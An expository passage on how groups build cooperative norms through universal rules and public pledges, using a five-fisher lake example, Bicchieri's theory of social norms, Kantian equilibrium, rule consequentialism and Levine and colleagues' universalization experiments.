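# Building cooperative norms with universal rules and public pledges

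## Cooperation problems, social norms and the two ways of building a norm

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by taking more or giving less, but everyone is worse off if everyone does this. Examples include overfishing, tax evasion, pollution and an office kitchen that nobody cleans. Governments handle some of these problems by law, but groups handle many others themselves through social norms. A social norm is roughly a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should.

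A group can build such a norm on purpose, and philosophers, psychologists and economists have given particular attention to two ways of doing so. One is universalization, in which members look for a rule that everyone could follow and press one another to justify their actions by it. Members can also make a public commitment by pledging in front of one another to keep the rule.

### Five fishers and a lake

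Five people fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide separately how much to take, and whatever they leave doubles by the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit. The numbers come from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to see how language models manage a shared resource (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024).

If each fisher takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100 by the start of the next month. After a year, each fisher has caught 120 tons and the lake is still full. If each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month, and each fisher's total catch stays at 20 tons.

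Now suppose one fisher takes 20 tons and the other four keep to 10. That leaves 40 tons, and the stock recovers only to 80. To bring it back to 100, the group has to leave 50 tons in the water the following month, which allows a catch of 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the fisher who took 20 catches 26 tons and each of the others catches 16, whereas the ten-ton rule would have given everybody 20. One person gains 6 tons, the other four lose 4 each, and the group as a whole catches 10 tons less. If nobody cuts back and the group takes 60 tons again in the second month, the stock falls from 80 to 40, which is too little for the 60 tons the five want in the third month.

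A sole owner of the lake would not face this dilemma, because a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month. A fisher who shares the lake with four others gives up a whole ton today and can count on perhaps a fifth of those two tons, or 0.4 tons. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish fisher who looks far ahead must weigh this month's catch against later ones. This reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because the other four can catch the fish that one person spares.

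### Public goods, common pools and thresholds

Economists often study social dilemmas in the laboratory with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. If five players start with 10 coins each and the pot is doubled, each ends with 20 coins when everyone contributes everything and 10 when nobody contributes. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the holdout ends with 26 and the others with 16. The figures match those in the lake example because a ton left in the water works like a contribution that is doubled and shared equally.

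The lake is a common-pool resource, meaning that every member can draw on it and whatever one member takes is no longer available to the others. When full, it yields 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the members take 51 tons in a month, 49 remain, and the next month begins with 98.

In a threshold problem, an action harms nobody if only a few people do it, but harms everyone if more than a certain number do. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, describe twenty vacationers who fish sustainably until a more powerful hook comes on the market. There is no harm if fewer than three of them use it, but if more than seven do, the fish population will certainly collapse by the end of the summer.

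The difference matters to anyone who has to argue for a rule. When five fishers take 10 tons each, the lake is at its limit, and anyone who takes more does damage from the first extra ton, so the others can object to the damage. But if they have grown cautious and take 8 tons each, one of them can take 18 and the lake will still refill, though it won't if two of them do. The lone fisher who takes 18 can truthfully say that nobody is worse off, so an objection has to rest on something other than harm. Universalization provides such an objection, which is why Levine and colleagues chose threshold problems to test whether people reason this way.

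### What makes a rule a social norm

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies to the kind of situation they are in. They also prefer to follow it provided that they hold two expectations:

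- an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow the rule;
- a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps stand ready to reward or punish them.

On the lake, the ten-ton rule is a norm if most fishers know it and would follow it as long as they thought that enough others took ten tons and would think badly of anyone who took more. How many others are enough varies from person to person.

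By this definition, a norm can exist even if hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have seen people return almost no favours, yet they all recognised the duty to do so and went to great lengths to avoid it. Establishing whether a group has a norm therefore requires finding out what its members expect, not only how often they act on it.

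People prefer to follow a social norm only if others do, which distinguishes it from a habit or a private moral belief. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning would continue if everyone else stopped, because they have their own reasons for doing it, and someone who privately believes killing is wrong would still refuse to kill. Bicchieri (2014) observes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, whereas few would accept "the other soldiers did it" as an excuse for murder. She concedes that the border between moral and social norms is open to debate, and that even deep moral commitments can give way where violence becomes routine. Laws differ from norms in that a state sets them out explicitly, names the people they bind and attaches formal penalties, while the sanctions for breaking a norm range from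 gossip to ostracism.

Bicchieri's account also explains how a norm can change a social dilemma. Suppose two players can each keep or break a cooperative rule. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from one player's point of view.

| Outcome | Purely self-interested player | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 2nd | 1st |
| Neither keeps it | 3rd | 2nd |
| The player breaks it, the other keeps it | 1st | 3rd |
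| The player keeps it, the other breaks it | 4th | 4th |

A self-interested player does better by breaking the rule whatever the other player does, while a norm follower does better by doing the same as the other player. Two norm followers therefore have two stable outcomes, both keeping the rule or both breaking it, because neither gains by changing course alone. This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, where the difficulty is knowing what the other will do. Bicchieri presents this as a rational reconstruction, a model that should yield correct predictions, and does not claim that people consult such rankings of outcomes before they act.

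Norm followers practise conditional cooperation, which means they cooperate as long as enough others do. This makes a norm fragile. Suppose one of the five fishers always cheats. A second keeps the rule only if all four others do, a third needs three, a fourth needs two and the last needs one. The cheating makes the second fisher stop keeping the rule, which makes the third stop, and so on until nobody keeps it, although four of the five were willing to cooperate.

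Experiments support the emphasis on what others do. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. They shifted dividers' expectations about what others did and what others approved of towards selfishness or fairness, sometimes in opposite directions. When the two conflicted, what dividers thought others did predicted their own choices. What they thought others approved of had no significant effect after controlling for this. A dictator game has no shared stock to protect, so the result does not carry over directly to a lake, but it suggests that approval alone may not be enough to build a norm.

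However, there is evidence that a rule has some influence of its own. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline version, 55–70% of the anonymous participants obeyed an arbitrary rule even though doing so left them worse off. Social expectations are only one of the four causes of conformity they identify, along with respect for rules as such, incentives and concern for other people. Still, 30–45% broke the rule. At that rate, a group of five would contain about two rule-breakers, and on the lake one is enough to start the decline.

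### What a universal rule and a pledge each add

Levine and colleagues use "universalize" to mean judging an act by what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. If all five fishers felt free to take 20 tons, and wanted to, the lake would be empty in a month, but it would last if they felt free to take only 10. Universalizing thus identifies a rule and provides a reason for it that any member can give to any other.

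Knowing the reason for a norm can help people keep it when nobody is watching. *The Rules We Live By* distinguishes three motives for keeping a norm: fear of punishment, the wish to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as reasonable. The first two depend on somebody noticing. A fisher who can land the catch unseen has only the third motive, and is more likely to find the ten-ton limit reasonable after seeing why it is ten tons and why it applies equally to everyone.

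A public commitment changes people's expectations of one another. When a fisher says "I will take 10 tons" in front of the others, they gain grounds to believe that one more person will keep the rule, and they learn that one more person accepts it. The fisher also gains a new reason to comply, because the others can now hold the fisher to a promise. Bicchieri counts public declarations and common pledges among the means that have helped groups abandon harmful norms. She argues that people in such groups need to be sure that what they hear about the others' real opinions is true and that everyone else is committed to changing.

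One objection is that a pledge may be cheap talk, a statement anyone can make and then break without penalty. A self-interested fisher who plans to take 20 tons has good reason to promise 10, because more fish remain if the promise persuades others to limit their catch. Pledges are more credible among norm followers because, as the table shows, a norm follower who intends to break the rule would rather the other broke it too, and so gains nothing from a false promise. But listeners cannot see how a speaker ranks the outcomes, so a pledge informs them only to the extent that they already believe the speaker would keep the rule if others did.

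Either mechanism can fail without the other. If all five fishers agree that 10 tons is the right limit but each expects the other four to take 20, none of them has a reason to go first, even though the rule is good and everyone can explain it. A fisher who takes only 10 leaves 10 tons in the lake, which grow to 20, and an equal share of that is 4. The fisher would get 14 tons over two months, compared with 20 immediately by taking 20 like the others.

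A firm pledge to a bad rule does no better. Suppose all five fishers promise to take 12 tons each month and keep the promise. The stock falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and in the third month they divide what is left. Each ends with 32 tons instead of 120. A rule can also be bad even if it preserves the stock. Four fishers might pledge to take 12 tons each and to keep the fifth off the water. Their total catch of 48 tons is sustainable, but the fifth fisher gets nothing.

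Bad rules can last a long time once people expect one another to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Bicchieri traces some of these to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately dislikes the rule, sees everyone else obey it and concludes that they approve. Pledges made under pressure could deepen this error, because each member would hear the others endorse a rule that they privately reject.

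These failures suggest an order for building a norm. The group first states the rule, because a pledge makes whatever rule it names hard to change, even a bad one. Members then use the rule to justify their conduct to one another while it is still easy to revise. They pledge only after that, and then they need a way to check that people keep their word, or conditional cooperators will start to leave. Researchers can measure how much each mechanism contributes by testing the two separately and together, for instance in groups of language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a situation, exchanges messages and chooses actions.

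## How to ask what would happen if everyone did it

A group that wants to find a rule everyone could follow can work through six steps:

1. Describe the act by what it does to the shared resource or task, leaving out who wants to do it.
2. List everyone in the same position, meaning everyone who could do the same thing with the same effect.
3. Imagine that all of them feel free to do it.
4. Count the interested parties, who are the people who would do the act if they felt free to.
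5. Compare the outcome if all the interested parties act with the outcome if nobody does.
6. State the rule. If the group is worse off when the interested parties act, nobody may do it. Otherwise anybody may.

The core of this procedure comes from Levine and colleagues, who write U(n) for the total benefit to the group when n people do the act. If nᵢ people want to do it, the act is wrong when U(nᵢ) is lower than U(0). In their example of the new fishing hook, suppose the fishery can support seven people using it. Anyone may use the hook if three fishers want to, but nobody may if ten want to, even though the first seven would do no damage.

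### The procedure on the lake

Suppose one of the five fishers wants to take 20 tons a month instead of 10. All five could take 20 tons from a full lake, and all five would want to because fish sells well. If they all did, each would end the year with 20 tons, compared with 120 if they all stayed at 10, so nobody may take 20.

That comparison rules out 20 tons but doesn't give a limit. To find one, the fishers repeat the comparison for other amounts. In the table, all five take the same catch every month until the lake can no longer supply it, and then divide what is left.

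| Monthly catch per fisher (tons) | Total per fisher after a year (tons) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 96 |
| 9 | 108 |
| 10 | 120 |
| 11 | 39 |
| 12 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 |

Taking one ton too many reduces each fisher's catch for the year by two-thirds, so the rule is that nobody takes more than 10 tons a month.

The answer depends on what the group counts as the outcome. If the fishers cared only about this year, their best common plan would be for each to take 10 tons a month for eleven months and 20 in the twelfth, which would give each 130 tons and empty the lake. They also need a standard for comparing outcomes. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* that people who imagine the same world may judge it by its total welfare or by whether each person in it could accept it. Suppose four fishers take 12.5 tons each and the fifth gets nothing. The total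 is 50 tons, the same as under the ten-ton rule, so the two arrangements differ only by the second standard.

Counting interested parties matters most in a threshold problem. If the five fishers otherwise take a cautious 8 tons each, the lake can sustain one catch of 18 tons but not two. When one fisher wants 18 tons and the other four have no use for more than 8, that fisher is the only interested party and may take the 18. If a second fisher also wants 18 tons, neither may take it, even if the second never acts on the wish.

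Step 3 therefore involves imagining an outcome, not forecasting one. A fisher who forecasts will ask whether their own catch is likely to push the lake's fish stock into decline. They will often find that it isn't, because the stock can withstand one more person overfishing when few others do, and will decline anyway when many do.

The fishers can also describe the act differently and run the procedure again. If they take turns, with one landing 18 tons each month while the others land 8 tons each, every fisher lands 50 tons over five months, an average of 10 a month. All five can feel free to land 18 tons when their turn comes.

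### Why the question is about feeling free

The everyday version of the question is "What if everyone did that?" If we took it literally, being a dentist would be wrong, because nobody would grow food if everyone were a dentist. Fishing the lake at all would also be wrong, because the lake would run out of fish if the whole town fished it.

Levine and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, rather than if everyone did it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and nothing goes wrong, because most people don't want to. Likewise, the townspeople can all feel free to fish as long as few of them want to.

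The two questions can also differ in the opposite direction. A driver might want to use the left side of the road in a country where people drive on the right. If everyone drove on the left, there would be no problem, so doing it is acceptable under the literal question. But if everyone felt free to drive on the left, some would and others wouldn't, and they would crash.

To answer the better question, the group must know what people would do if they felt free to. In a small group, members can ask one another, although someone who wants permission has a reason to understate how many others want it. In larger or more complicated situations, they have to work it out. Kwon and colleagues did this by simulating eight figures queuing for water on a map. They assumed that figures free to leave the queue would each take roughly the shortest path to the water, treating the others as obstacles and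 planning again at every step. Leaving the queue can pass the test on open ground with several pools, where everyone can do it without much trouble, but fail where the water lies behind a narrow entrance and the figures get in each other's way.

If something is allowed only because few people want to do it, the permission should last only while demand stays low. Three people who want to fish may become ten when the price of fish rises, so the group needs to recount them from time to time.

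### Four versions from philosophy

Philosophers have proposed several tests of this kind, and they would have a fisher ask different things.

Immanuel Kant's version, from 1785, applies to a maxim, the personal rule someone acts on, including its purpose. The fisher asks, "Could I want everyone to act on my maxim and still achieve my purpose?" Kant's best-known example is a person who borrows money on a promise they don't intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan this way. A fisher who takes 20 tons a month in order to live off the lake has a similar problem, because if everyone adopted that maxim, nobody could live off the lake. On Kant's view, the maxim is wrong because the fisher cannot consistently will it for everyone, regardless of how much harm it would cause.

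The American philosopher Marcus Singer focused on consequences. According to his generalization argument, if the results of everyone doing something would be disastrous, nobody ought to do it without adequate justification. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* credits his 1961 work with bringing the term "generalization" to prominence, and illustrates the issue with Molly, who stays home on election day. She gains some free time without affecting her candidate's result, but if enough of the candidate's other supporters reasoned as she did, the result could change. Singer dealt with cases like the dentist by adding that the argument doesn't apply if it would also be disastrous for nobody to do the thing. For example, a world where everyone was a farmer would fail, but people would starve if nobody farmed, so the argument doesn't count against farming.

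The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that when we say someone ought to do something, we prescribe it for every case with the same features, whoever is in it. The fisher must ask, "Would I still prescribe this if I were in each of the other fishers' places, with their wants?" Someone who proposes to keep the fifth fisher off the water must accept being kept off in a case where they are the fifth.

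Rule consequentialists judge whole sets of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* prefers a formulation based on acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation to one based on universal acceptance. Under that formulation, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that has the greatest expected value when accepted that widely. So the fisher asks, "Which rules would work best if nearly everyone accepted them?" Acceptance produces compliance and also reassures people about what others will do. But teaching and learning the rules takes effort, which has to be subtracted from a code's benefits. If a simple code is worth n and the effort of teaching it subtracts 1, while a complicated code is worth n + 5 and the effort subtracts 7, the simple code comes out ahead by 1.

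All four tests can rule out the 20-ton catch, but they differ in what else they can decide. Kant's and Singer's tests do not decide between 8 tons and 10, since neither catch defeats anyone's purpose or leads to disaster. A rule consequentialist prefers 10, which gives every fisher 24 tons more over the year, and also prefers 10 tons every month to the rota of 18 and 8, because the average is the same and a fixed amount is easier to teach.

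### Kantian equilibrium

Economists have expressed the same idea as a formula. Roemer (2018) contrasts two kinds of player in a game where everyone has the same options and preferences. A Nash player, the kind economists usually assume, takes the others' actions as given and chooses the best response to them. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none can gain by changing their action alone. A Kantian player instead looks for the single strategy they would most like everyone to play.

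John Roemer calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium. Let π(a, …, a) be the payoff to each player when all of them choose action a. Then a is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

π(a, …, a) ≥ π(b, …, b) for every other available action b.

If the fishers on the lake choose one fixed monthly catch for the whole year, the equilibrium is 10 tons, the highest entry in the table. They don't need to care about one another to choose it. Roemer attributes their cooperation to solidarity, meaning that people with common interests recognize that they share a situation and work together because it is the best way for each to reach their own goal.

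If each player always loses when another takes more, the Kantian equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other combination of actions makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) states this result, which is Roemer's, and builds a learning method for artificial agents on the equilibrium. When a group of fishers have unequal catches, for example, the one who takes the least would gain if the others came down to the same level. But that fisher would then do no better than at the Kantian equilibrium, which is the best common level. So any unequal arrangement leaves at least this fisher worse off than the equilibrium does.

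Bharadwaj and colleagues note that this holds only if players choose definite actions, because leaving the choice to chance can sometimes do better. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 0. The simple Kantian equilibrium gives each player 3. If each cooperated with a probability of five in six, they would average about 3.08.

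The theory draws less on Kant than its name suggests. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) calls the connection to his ideas quite loose and suggests rule utilitarianism, the form of rule consequentialism that counts only welfare, as another interpretation. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, likewise places the economists' approach closer to rule consequentialism. The formula is a short version of step 5 because a Kantian player compares outcomes.

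### Homo moralis

A Kantian player ignores what the others are really doing, while a Nash player considers nothing else. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe people in between, whom they call *homo moralis*. If such a person chooses x while the other player chooses y, their utility is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term is the payoff they actually get, and the second is the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as they did. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the second. At κ = 0 they are purely self-interested, and at κ = 1 they are purely Kantian. Grillo reports that Alger and Weibull showed these are the only stable preferences under a certain evolutionary process, in which people cannot observe one another's preferences but meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance.

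Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose first that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth (1 − κ) × 3 + κ × 3 = 3. Defecting is worth (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ. Cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 4κ, which means κ > 1/2.

Now suppose the other player defects. Cooperating is worth (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ, and defecting is worth (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 1 = 1. Cooperation is better if κ > 1/3.

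| κ | Other cooperates: value of cooperating / defecting | Other defects: value of cooperating / defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 / 3.4 | 1.2 / 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 2.6 | 1.8 / 1 |
| 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

The person in the row for 0.4 oddly defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the reverse of what a conditional cooperator does. This happens because the moral term favours cooperation by 2 points in both cases, while defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Other payoffs can reverse this pattern. If the four payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and −1, cooperation would need κ > 1/3 against a cooperator and κ > 1/2 against a defector, so someone with κ = 0.4 would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

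At κ = 0.6, the person in the table cooperates whatever the other player does, and gets nothing when the other defects. So a taste for universal rules does not by itself make a person follow a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which requires being willing to comply *because* enough others do.

### Rules tailored to one person

A fisher with the only red boat on the lake might propose that anyone with a red boat may take 18 tons while the others keep to 8. The rule names nobody and applies to everyone, and it passes a careless version of the procedure because the only interested party is the fisher who proposed it.

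Hare replies that the fisher must accept the rule for imaginary cases as well as real ones, including a case where someone else owns the red boat. Singer replies instead that any of the five fishers could use the same form of argument, because one is the oldest, another lives nearest the lake and a third has a name beginning with Q. If the argument is good for one of them, it is good for all, and together they would take 90 tons.

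The remedy belongs in the first two steps of the procedure. The description may include a feature only if it affects what the act does or why someone has a claim to do it. A ton of fish caught from a red boat depletes the lake as much as a ton caught from a blue one, so all five fishers are in the same position. A household's hunger can be included because it gives a reason that others could share and that the group can check. If one hungry household gets 12 tons, the other four can take 9.5 each and the lake will still refill. The group must then ask how many other households would qualify.

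Members can still disagree about which features matter, and people tend to find their own circumstances relevant. But the procedure requires a fisher who wants an exception to state openly which feature justifies it and to grant the same exception to anyone else who has that feature.

### Lyons and the full description of an act

In 1965 the American philosopher David Lyons argued that the test, properly applied, amounts to judging acts one at a time. The cautious fishers who take 8 tons each can illustrate his argument.

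A fair description of an act has to include everything that affects its results. Whether an 18-ton catch does damage depends on what the others take, so the full description is "taking 18 tons while the other four take 8". At most one fisher can do this at a time, because the others must each be taking 8. The lake therefore still refills if everyone who fits the description does it. The catch passes the test, just as it would if we looked only at the effects of this one catch. Any act can be described this way, so asking what would happen if everyone did it seems to add nothing.

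One reply is that people have to be able to use the rule. Taking 18 tons when the others take 8 is harmless if that full description is true, but permitting everyone to act on it can empty the lake, because the five fishers decide separately and cannot see one another's nets. Each may believe that the others are taking 8 this month. If all five then take 18 tons, they remove 90, and the 10 left grow to only 20.

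Rule consequentialists face a similar objection, that they should keep adding exceptions to a rule until it allows every act that would do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that they should compare rules by the effects of teaching and accepting them. If a rule against stealing had many exceptions, it would be harder to learn, people would be tempted to decide that an exception applied to them, and everyone else would be less sure of their property.

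These replies rely on facts about people, and Lyons has a point where the facts are different. If the fishers could see every catch as it came in, they could safely allow one extra-large catch, and a strict 8-ton limit would waste 10 tons a month. But they would still have to decide who gets the extra fish. They could settle that with a rule all five could accept, such as taking turns, but not by judging each act on its own, because an 18-ton catch has the same effect on the lake whoever lands it.

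Critics have also called it incoherent to choose rules for their good consequences and then follow them when breaking them would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that rule consequentialism contains no overriding commitment to maximize the good. The theory claims only that rules are selected solely by their consequences and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. The entry concedes that this defence is weaker for someone whose only reason for adopting the theory was that good consequences are what matters.

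### When others do not comply

The rule that would be best if everyone followed it may be bad to follow alone. A Kantian player who meets a defector gets 0 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to defection. On the lake, a fisher who keeps to 10 tons while the other four take 20 gives up fish without saving the stock.

Philosophers have responded by assuming less than full acceptance. If everybody accepted and obeyed the rules, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and bring no benefit, so a theory that assumes full compliance would leave them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests assessing rules at around 90% acceptance, though any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, by Hooker and Fletcher, contrasts this fixed-rate approach, which Brad Hooker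 has defended, with Michael Ridge's proposal to assess a rule across all levels of acceptance.

For a small group, Ridge's proposal is easy to apply. Five fishers can ask what happens if all of them follow the rule, then if four do, then three. The ten-ton limit fails if even one of them takes 20 tons every month. A better rule adjusts the catch to the stock by letting each fisher take a fifth of whatever the lake holds above 50 tons. That is still 10 tons each from a full lake, so nothing changes while everyone complies. With one cheat, the stock settles at about 67 tons. With two, it falls to 28 tons by the third month, and the cheats take all that remains.

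Even with one cheat the result is hardly fair, since the cheat lands 20 tons a month and the others about 3.3 each. The repaired rule therefore usually depends on other people's behaviour as well as the state of the resource. The fishers might agree to take only their fifth as long as at least three of the other four do the same, and otherwise to stop limiting their catch. This rule passes the original test, because if all five accept it, each takes 10 tons. It also covers what to do when others cheat, and one cheat is not enough to release the other four from their limit.

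Such rules need to specify a first move, because two people who each wait for the other to cooperate can wait forever without either of them breaking the rule. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Two players who follow this rule get 3 points each in every round. Someone who follows it against a player who always defects loses only one point, by getting 0 instead of 1 in the first round.

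Following rules rigidly can also do harm in an emergency. Rule consequentialists therefore add a rule to prevent disaster even if that means breaking another rule. It applies only when far more is at stake than usual, so a fisher could exceed the limit to feed a starving village but not to profit from a good price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the boundary is vague. A group can make it clearer by listing in advance what counts as an emergency.

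### Members with unequal needs or positions

So far every fisher has had the same needs and opportunities. When these differ, "the same act" may mean the same amount, the same share or the same sacrifice. The group has to choose one of these meanings before it can ask what would happen if everyone did the same act.

Suppose the five households on the lake have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 members. The same monthly limit of 2.5 tons per person allows each household between 5 and 15 tons, depending on its size, and 50 tons in total. The smallest household gets half of what an equal division would give it, but over a year it still catches 60 tons, compared with 20 if all five empty the lake in the first month.

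Roemer has a version of Kantian equilibrium for people in unequal positions. In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, a fisher increases their work by some factor only if they would be happy for everyone else to increase theirs by the same factor. The group is in equilibrium when nobody would like everyone to scale their work up or down by the same factor. If everyone does at least some work, this outcome is efficient, but it is not necessarily better for everyone.

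Grillo shows this with two people who pay for a public good, such as a park, that both enjoy no matter who pays for it. One has an income of 1 and the other an income of 3. Each person's payoff is the total paid for the good multiplied by the income they keep. If each considers only their own interest, the poorer person pays nothing and the richer pays 1.5, which gives payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. If they instead universalize a share of income, each pays the share they would most like everyone to pay. Both would choose half, so they pay 0.5 and 1.5. The total paid rises to 2 and the richer person's payoff rises to 3, but the poorer person's payoff falls to 1, which gives them good reason to reject the rule.

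Grillo proposes treating contributions as alike if they give everyone the same gain over the outcome without cooperation. The poorer person then contributes 0.1875 and the richer 1.8125. Their payoffs are 1.625 and 2.375, so each gains 0.125. They must measure their gains on a common scale, which is easy for fish but hard for goods such as leisure or safety. They can avoid comparing gains by treating contributions as alike when they bring everyone the same proportion of the way towards an agreed target, but agreeing on the target is already a large part of the problem.

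Alger and Weibull handle unequal roles differently, by supposing that each player is equally likely to end up in any of them. A person then chooses a plan that covers every role and asks how well it would work if everyone adopted it. This is fair as long as people can put aside their actual roles, but someone who already knows they own the big boat may refuse to bargain as if they didn't.

Equal gains have the opposite weakness, because they leave existing advantages in place. Grillo accepts that the appeal of an equal division depends on whether the outcome without cooperation is a fair starting point. Suppose that without an agreement, one fisher with a big boat takes 60 of the lake's 100 tons and the other four take 10 each. With an agreement, the lake yields 600 tons over the year. Equal gains would give the fisher with the big boat 160 tons and the others 110 each, whereas an equal division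 would give everyone 120. All five do better under either rule than without an agreement, so mutual benefit cannot settle the choice between them.

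## Whether people judge and act by the rule they could want for everyone

Universalization helps build a norm only if people judge acts by it and that judgment affects what they do. Psychologists have directly tested whether people judge this way by asking them about strangers in stories and videos. The experiments on behavior, which use real money, mostly test related ideas such as the golden rule, so they are weaker evidence about universalization.

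### A model of the judgment and its rivals

Levine and colleagues turn their comparison of the group's benefit with nobody acting, U(0), and with all the interested parties acting, U(nᵢ), into a prediction of how likely someone is to find an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

The number τ (tau) sets how strongly the difference between the two benefits affects the judgment, and β (beta) sets whether people lean towards permission or prohibition when the difference is close to zero.

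Suppose the collapse of a fishery counts as a loss of one unit, τ is 3 and β is −1.5. The chance that someone accepts the act is then 82% when there are too few interested parties to cause a collapse, and 18% when there are enough.

Other theories make different predictions about a lone fisher who uses the powerful new hook when others would like to use it but won't.

| Theory | What people ask | Effect of more people wanting to use the hook |
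|---|---|---|
| Universalization | What if everyone felt free to use it? | Acceptance drops at the harm threshold and stays low |
| Outcome | What difference will one more user make? | None |
| Pessimistic outcome | What difference will one more user make if everyone who wants to use it does? | Acceptance drops near the threshold, then recovers |
| Rule | Is there a rule against it? | None |
| Norm | How many others think it is wrong? | Acceptance drops if people who hold back seem to disapprove, whether or not the hook can do harm |

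Acceptance recovers under the pessimistic theory because, far beyond the threshold, the fish are doomed anyway and one more hook changes nothing.

### The fishing-hook studies

Levine and colleagues first tested whether people find the argument convincing when someone else supplies it. Participants read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and considered four explanations of why each act was wrong. For threshold problems, 77% of responses endorsed the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, compared with 32% for unfairness and 20% for harm. For acts such as hitting someone, 90% endorsed harm, but 52% also endorsed the "if everyone did it" explanation, so people sometimes accept it even when a simpler objection is enough.

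In the main studies, participants had to decide for themselves whether an act was wrong. John, one of the twenty vacationers on the lake, wants to use the new hook. He learns from the others that none of them will use it. In one version of the story, they aren't interested because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish stock. In both versions John will be the only user, and one hook does no harm. Yet 76% of participants found his act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everybody was (n = 608). The results were similar for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams.

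A theory based on outcomes or existing rules cannot explain the gap, because John's hook has the same effect in both versions and neither version has a rule against it. The pessimistic theory also fails, since nineteen interested people are far past the threshold. The norm theory could still explain the gap, because people may assume that the nineteen who hold back think the hook is wrong.

Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which they kept the others' behaviour the same and varied the harm that widespread use of the hook would do. All the vacationers were interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and none knew whether the hook could damage the fish stock. Some participants read that the fish would die out if more than five people used it, and 51% of them accepted John's act. Others read that no number of hooks would do any harm, and 93% of them accepted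 it (n = 250).

Fear that even one hook is risky cannot explain the earlier gap between 76% and 44%, because the threshold was the same in both of those stories. It might still lead a cautious participant to object to John in the first version. When Levine and colleagues later asked about the consequences, 14.6% said that a single user would make things worse.

The analysis excluded about 40% of recruits in each of these two studies because they failed control questions, some of which checked whether they believed that nobody else would use the hook. The percentages therefore describe people who accepted that John would be the only one using it, which members of a real group often have good reason to doubt.

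### Whose welfare counts

Fishing stories cannot show whether people apply Kant's test or a rule consequentialist's, because a collapse of the fish stock would both defeat John's purpose and harm everyone else.

Levine and colleagues separated the effect on John from the effect on everyone with a scenario in which he runs a tour boat on a lake where others fish. A new motor oil would increase his profits and those of the fishermen, but the fish would die if too many people used it. John doesn't depend on the fish, and 90% of a separate group of participants thought that he would be at least as able to reach his goal if everyone used the oil. Only 14% thought that people on the lake in general would be no worse off.

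Participants were still more likely to accept John's using the oil when the others had no interest in it (about 71%) than when many others wanted it (42%), much the same pattern as in the fishing version. So a fisher who argues for a limit may need to show only that others would suffer from an exception, even if the person who wants it would not.

### How many people universalize

These averages compare different people, so they can't show who changes their mind. In a further study, 350 participants each judged John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested in the hook. For some participants, the damage began after four users and the stock was gone at seven, while for others it began after ten and the stock was gone at thirteen.

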